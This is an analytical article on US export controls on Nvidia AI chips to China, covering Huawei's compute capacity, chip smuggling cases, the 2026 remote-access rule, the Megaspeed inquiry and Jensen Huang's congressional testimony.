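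The zero market share Huang later cited can't be blamed on Washington alone. The US government was willing to license the H20 from July 2025 and the H200 from January 2026, while Beijing was discouraging or blocking purchases. The figure also stopped being accurate for a while. If China's market is worth $50 billion a year, as Huang says, then $2.4 billion in a quarter is about a fifth of that quarter's market.

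Nvidia's lost sales in China have become small relative to its growth elsewhere. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, and about 2% of it, $2.4 billion, came from China. Memory and advanced packaging are scarce, so when Nvidia doesn't build an H200 for China, it can use those supplies for chips it sells elsewhere. The controls therefore cost Nvidia less than the Chinese sales it gave up, at least while demand elsewhere exceeds supply.

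Whether the controls failed depends on their aim. If it was to stop China from building capable models, they failed, since China's best models are only some months behind America's. They also failed to protect Nvidia's position in China, but they were not meant to do that. Defenders of the controls usually have the more modest aim of keeping China's compute well below America's, so that Chinese labs train smaller models, run fewer copies and reach new capabilities later. Judging whether the controls have achieved this requires an estimate of how many chips China can make itself.

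### How many chips Huawei can make

One of the largest known collections of Huawei's Ascend AI chips is at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute. The H100 is the original Hopper chip, and a chip with half its peak speed counts as half an H100. The estimate is based on satellite images, the power the site's cooling equipment could support, company disclosures and the chips available to Huawei.

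Epoch AI calculated that this was only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 had around 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Chinese companies have Nvidia chips elsewhere, so Horinger alone is a poor measure of the country's total capacity. But a lab training one very large model benefits from having its chips in one place, and China is far behind in how many it has at a single site.

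Horinger is also a test of Huang's point about electricity. The site's computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while Nvidia's H100 servers need roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Huawei's weaker chips therefore use around 60% more power for the same computing power. China has enough electricity for that, so Huang is right that electricity need not stop it, but the supply of chips is a harder limit.

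The bottleneck here is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories learn to make it. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplied together, these figures put Nvidia's total compute output at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

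An analysis published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping the controls and is just as pessimistic about Huawei. It calculates that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia. These comparisons somewhat overstate the gap between the two countries, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Huawei is not China's only chipmaker. Both also depend on forecasts of Chinese memory production, which may be too low. But an estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor for Huawei to look like a full replacement for Nvidia.

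Huang's supporters object that counting chips misses how Huawei competes. Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, argues that Huawei builds whole systems, joining many less powerful chips with optical links and pooling their memory, so no single chip needs to match Nvidia's. This argument works well against comparisons of one Ascend with one Nvidia chip, but less well against a shortage of memory, since a system with more chips also needs more memory.

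Chinese chips are clearly useful, though. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, noted that these chips had started to run popular models and were beginning to train some. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. A year and a half earlier, sceptics could dismiss Huang's talk of DeepSeek running on Huawei hardware as speculation.

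"Substantial" could mean a tenth of the traffic or most of it, and DeepSeek did not say that it had trained the model on those chips. Running a model is easier than training one, because a company can send each user's request to a separate group of chips, and a fault in one group affects only the requests it was handling. In training, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks, so faults and poor software do much more damage. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, makes the stronger claim. It says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* left open whether that claim, and leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder about Huawei's systems, were technically plausible.

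People in China's AI industry have complained of a shortage of compute. In January 2026, eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* described Chinese technology leaders lowering expectations about overtaking America. These complaints suggest that the controls did reduce the supply of compute. By the second half of 2026, however, Beijing was causing some of the shortage by keeping H200s out, so Washington was not responsible for all of it.

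### Whether the controls started China's chip drive

Huang said at Computex that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the energy and state support to speed up. Critics often answer that China was going to build its own chips anyway, and the dates support this. Beijing made semiconductors a priority in its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan of 2015, and Huawei announced the first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the controls on AI chips. But America put Huawei on its trade blacklist in 2019 and cut it off from Taiwanese factories in 2020, so these broader restrictions may have sped up the company's chip development.

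But Huang's word was "accelerate", a smaller and more plausible claim than "cause". Before October 2022, a Chinese internet company had little reason to buy a Huawei Ascend chip when it could buy a better Nvidia chip with better software. The controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and customers bring revenue, bug reports and programmers.

If the ban were the main reason China was developing its own chips, relaxing it should have weakened that effort. Washington relaxed it twice, for the H20 in 2025 and the H200 in 2026, and both times Beijing held back purchases to protect its own industry. Huang could reply that the damage was done by then. The US had changed the rules in 2022, in 2023 and again in April 2025, and a government that has lost its supply three times has good reason not to rely on it. We can't know what Beijing would have done without the controls,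 so the evidence can't settle how much of its attitude they created.

According to Epoch AI, the controls on chipmaking equipment help confine Huawei to 5- to 7-nanometre processes, and its long-term workaround, a way of stacking circuits vertically called LogicFolding, won't appear in an Ascend chip until 2030. So the ban on Nvidia's chips raised demand for Huawei's, but the equipment controls kept Huawei from making enough of them. Huang's complaint is mostly about the chip ban, and it would be much more serious if America had not also restricted equipment.

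### What leverage the sales give

Huang wants Chinese developers to depend on American technology. Ordinarily, that would give America leverage only if China bought the chips and would suffer if America stopped selling them. Events in 2026 cast doubt on the first condition by showing that Beijing can overrule developers who may prefer Nvidia. It limited what Chinese companies could import even though they needed more compute and had American permission to buy it.

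The second condition is also awkward for Huang, because using this leverage would mean threatening to cut off the chips with an export control. If a cut-off only makes China stronger, as Huang argues, Chinese officials have no reason to fear it.

Huang is thinking of a slower kind of influence, built on developers' habit of writing for CUDA. On a 2025 earnings call, he said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad", according to ABC News. He told Patel in 2026 that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country".

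The state of Chinese software gives this some support. Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. When they can't, it thinks they may train on Chinese chips at a higher cost. Huang can take this as proof that sales would keep developers on CUDA, while his critics can take it as proof that withholding the chips makes Chinese AI slower and more expensive today. Both readings are correct, so the choice between selling and withholding depends on whether a lead in compute now is worth more than keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's software later.

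Critics also doubt that the hold would benefit America much. A Chinese lab that trains on Nvidia chips still owns the resulting model and decides what to do with it. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis warned that large H200 exports would help Chinese labs close the gap and let Chinese companies build data centres abroad that compete with American ones. In Huang's five-layer cake, America would keep the chip layer but lose ground in infrastructure and models. That outcome would still satisfy Huang's first principle for the Senate, that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology.

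Ten thousand H200s per company are too few to keep a country's developers using CUDA, so Huang's strategy requires much larger sales. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis found that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. Even the 600,000 in Hong Kong would provide more than seven times the compute at Horinger, since an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, with more memory.

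## Whether restricted Nvidia chips reach China

Chinese labs can use Nvidia chips without a licensed sale by buying smuggled chips, which is illegal, or by renting time on chips in another country, which was mostly legal until November 2026. Huang spent much of 2025 playing down the smuggling.

### The two-ton argument

Huang told Bloomberg in Taipei on 17 May 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). Diversion means passing a restricted chip from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one, and smuggling means doing so illegally across a border. Huang argued that a Grace Blackwell system "is nearly two tons", so nobody would be carrying one off in a pocket or a backpack. He added that Nvidia's customers knew diversion was forbidden, wanted to keep buying, and so monitored themselves "very carefully".

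The argument covers Nvidia's flagship product at the time, a multimillion-dollar cabinet holding as many as 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. Nvidia had been shipping it in quantity for only a few months. The argument leaves out the H100 and H200, which Nvidia had sold for longer and which America then also barred from China. Nvidia sells these as single boards weighing a kilogram or two, and computer makers build them into servers that typically hold eight and weigh about 130 kilograms.

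A weight of two tons does little to prevent smuggling, because Nvidia's lawful customers receive these systems as ordinary freight and a buyer who wants to resell one can ship it the same way. The joke about backpacks, like Nvidia's reply to Anthropic two weeks earlier, was about a traveller with a few chips in his luggage, but a company ordering servers by the hundred is a bigger risk.

Huang's point about customers is stronger, since a cloud company that depends on Nvidia has good reason to avoid being cut off. But a middleman who can resell restricted chips at a large markup has the opposite incentive and may not care about next year's allocation. Singapore was already investigating possible breaches when Huang spoke.

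### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

On 8 December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network based partly in Texas. According to its court documents, the network exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is a little over 5,000 chips, some of which never left the United States. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty in October 2025, and prosecutors charged two other businessmen. Also on 8 December, Trump announced that he had approved H200 sales to China.

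The second case is much larger, but its claims were unproven when prosecutors announced it. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and two other people tied to the company. The indictment alleged that a company in South-East Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as part of the scheme, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro.

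If the allegation is true, half a billion dollars' worth of servers went to China in the weeks just before Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. That would make his statement badly wrong, but it would not show that he was lying, because prosecutors had not yet made either case public and he may not have known about the shipments.

Court cases include only the smuggling that investigators have found. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If most of those 140,000 were H100s, they would provide more compute than Huawei's 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger, while 10,000 H100s would provide about an eighth as much as Horinger. Smuggling in 2024 could therefore have been a minor source of advanced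 chips for China or one of its main ones. The estimate doesn't cover 2025, when most of the alleged Super Micro shipments to China took place.

### Renting chips abroad

The law treated smuggling very differently from remote access, which means renting chips in another country's data centre, though politicians often mention the two together.

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre could therefore rent Chinese customers the use of chips that it could not have shipped to them, so a Chinese model trained on Nvidia's best chips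 is not necessarily evidence of smuggling.

The bureau narrowed the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Officials will judge applications case by case. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

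"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800:

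12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same processing speed, so the threshold is a little over a third of that cluster. A Chinese lab can still rent several hundred H100s without triggering the rule, which is enough for experiments but few for training a leading model. A lab could also try to stay below the threshold by renting in several places. The rule partly addresses this by counting data centres together if they are networked to work as one, but it does not clearly cover a lab that rents from unconnected companies and runs separate experiments at each.

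A larger exception covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. The bureau argues that these systems do not pose the same threat. But the chips that rank videos can also train language models, and some of China's largest AI developers are internet companies with enormous recommender systems. Officials will therefore have to determine how the chips are being used, which is harder than locating them.

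A separate part of the rule, aimed at smuggling, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions.

Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese companies. If courts accept those assertions, some remote access that the industry thought lawful may have been unlawful. Some may also have been unlawful for other reasons, such as a false statement about who would use the chips. Still, the published advice from 2009 and 2014 makes it hard to call remote access in general smuggling.

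### Megaspeed

The main question about Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the congressional inquiries, is whether its chips were smuggled or only rented out. Megaspeed's records list $13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware deals, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the chips stayed in data centres outside China, Chinese customers could in principle have rented them legally. If a tenth of the hardware by value ended up in China, it would be worth about twice as much as the alleged exports in the Texas and Super Micro cases combined. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed and other companies diverted chips to China, but it has not publicly established that Megaspeed did.

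The Commerce Department halted its own investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to a New York Times report described in Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. The timing suggests that the intervention led Commerce to stop, but does not prove it.

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, gave House investigators his account on 2 December 2026. *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican summary, says that Jensen Huang and two senior Nvidia executives met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer in 2025 and discussed Singapore's investigation of her. Teter was not there but learned of the meeting by email, and understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer,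 then to Jeffrey Kessler at the Commerce Department. Kessler sent him to the enforcement officials, who told him it would be "highly unusual" to give him information about a continuing investigation.

In this account, Teter asked about the investigation but learned little. The committee does not report that he asked anyone to drop it. He did say that one "must consider the possibility" that Jensen Huang wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang. This is a notable admission from the company's own lawyer, though he could only guess at Huang's motive. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may be able to say more about the halted inquiry. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, and that the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not come.

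Nvidia eventually stopped selling to Megaspeed, but accounts differ on when. Teter said he ordered the block in October 2025, while Mollman reports that senators asked Huang about a decision to stop in June of that year. Nvidia could have paused sales in June and made the block formal in October, or one of the dates may be wrong. If sales continued until October, Nvidia would have had four more months to sell to a customer it already distrusted.

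### Huang's testimony

Huang became more direct about smuggling during the first week of December 2026. On 1 December he told House investigators under oath that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. The investigators repeatedly asked whether he stood by his 2025 statement. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he would not answer and instead pointed to Nvidia's export compliance procedures. Two days later he told Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

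When Elizabeth Warren put Huang's earlier denials to him, he replied, "It was not a lie", and said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. But his 2025 denial covered "any AI chip diversion", so a belief about Megaspeed, even if sincere, could explain only part of it.

Huang also defended Nvidia's conduct to the Senate. He said he believed that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them to China or would do so. That could be true even if customers had diverted billions of dollars' worth of chips, as long as Nvidia had not believed they were doing it. American export law sets a wider test. It defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, which regulators can infer from a person's conscious disregard of facts, so a seller who avoids forming a belief can still break the law.

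Nvidia's observations about Megaspeed therefore matter more than its conclusions. Huang told senators that Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's data centres and got the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". He gave this as the reason for ending sales, which is to Nvidia's credit, but it is hard to reconcile with his belief that Megaspeed had diverted nothing. A supplier can be suspicious enough to stop selling to a customer without being sure of wrongdoing, but it can then hardly say that there is no evidence at all. Teter told the House that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. For a company of Megaspeed's size, 50 chips would be trivial if they were an inventory error, but less so if nobody had checked any others.

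In his House interview two days earlier, according to the committee's summary, Huang did not recall or know why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, how many chips it had sold the company, how much revenue they had brought in, what checks it had made, or whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries. He did remember thinking that Megaspeed had "good operations". Between the two sessions, he may have looked up why the sales ended, but Megaspeed was a main subject of the House interview, and he had had weeks to prepare.

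The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" over 11 hours of questioning, or about one every two and a half minutes. This is a critics' tally and does not separate evasive answers from honest ones. The head of a company with Nvidia's revenue would not normally know each customer's subsidiaries, but Huang could be expected to know roughly how much a customer worth billions had bought, particularly one whose legal troubles he had discussed in person.

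His undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang gives lawmakers another reason to doubt his account, though Reuters could not confirm her suspected links to Chinese intelligence (*US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement*, 2026). Nvidia reinstated him before Congress had questioned him about its dealings with Megaspeed.

Todd Blanche, the attorney general, told ABC on 6 December that the Justice Department had no evidence of a crime by Huang or Nvidia. He said investigators were looking at Nvidia "not because of potential crimes they've committed, but because of who they are" and whom they deal with. He blamed brokers, many of whom the department has charged. On the same programme, the House chairman John Moolenaar called Huang's testimony "not credible".

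Blanche's statement carries some weight, since his department has seen documents and interviews that Congress may not have. But according to Reuters, the department never formally investigated Huang before he was reinstated. It drew its conclusion from its inquiries into Super Micro and Megaspeed, in which Nvidia was a cooperating supplier and not a target. Those investigators were looking for smugglers, so their finding nothing against Nvidia is weaker evidence than the same result from an investigation of Nvidia itself. Reuters' sources said the conclusion could change as the inquiries continue. Gooding reports in *DOJ Pressed on Trump’s Claim Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was ‘Exonerated’* that when reporters asked Blanche on 24 November whether the department had investigated Huang, he replied that he did not understand the question.

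### Nvidia's new safeguards

Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology that helps identify where its chips are, and had created new posts to oversee compliance and national security. He also promised to share information with the government about possible diversion.

Location checks address the argument that two-ton systems are too heavy to smuggle, because they show where a system is regardless of its weight. Their value depends on who has to use them. Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software was optional when the company described it in December 2025, and a smuggler would not install it. A chip that stops reporting could be in storage, broken or in China. Still, a list of such chips would give inspectors somewhere to start, especially if Nvidia refused further sales to customers who could not account for them.

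Nvidia also has limited knowledge of its own supply chain. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) quotes Huang telling senators, "We sell chips to computer companies", and those companies build and sell the servers. Teter said Nvidia had blocked sales to entities in Alice Huang's network since November. Most worryingly, he indicated that Nvidia may not have told the computer makers that distribute its products in South-East Asia. A blocked customer could then buy the same chips inside another company's server. Telling the manufacturers would cost Nvidia almost nothing and require no new technology.

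The new posts may help with a conflict inside the company. Huang testified that he had relied on Teter for export compliance, customer checks and dealings with the government. Early in 2026, according to the committee, Teter also collected edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies to the security conditions that Washington was drafting for H200 sales, and presented their position to American officials at Kessler's request. He was therefore speaking for buyers while also being responsible for keeping chips from the wrong ones. When investigators asked him about reports that two proposed intermediaries for those sales were smuggling fronts, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. It matters if the licence depends on who uses the chips, because a permitted internet company and a military laboratory may be in the same city.

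### Smuggled chips and Chinese talent

The smuggling cases are good evidence that buyers in China want more American compute than they can get legally, and that Huawei's chips have not replaced Nvidia's for all of them, since people don't pay a markup and risk prison for chips they could easily do without. The cases count against Huang's claim that China already has plenty, and in favour of Patel's view that good researchers need chips to be productive.

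The published smuggling cases don't show that Chinese research is copied. A smuggled H100 is the same chip that an American lab buys openly, and it comes without a model design, training data or instructions for making a good model. The lab has to get those from its own researchers, from published work or by distillation, which requires access to a rival's model but not its chips. The cases also mostly concern brokers and servers, and they don't establish which labs used the chips or which models those labs trained with them.

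Smuggling makes it harder to judge how efficiently Chinese labs use chips. When a lab produces a strong model on a small declared stock of chips, Huang can credit its researchers with doing more with less. If the lab also had smuggled chips, or rented some in Malaysia, it had more chips than it declared, and its researchers deserve less credit for efficiency, though they could still deserve plenty for the model.
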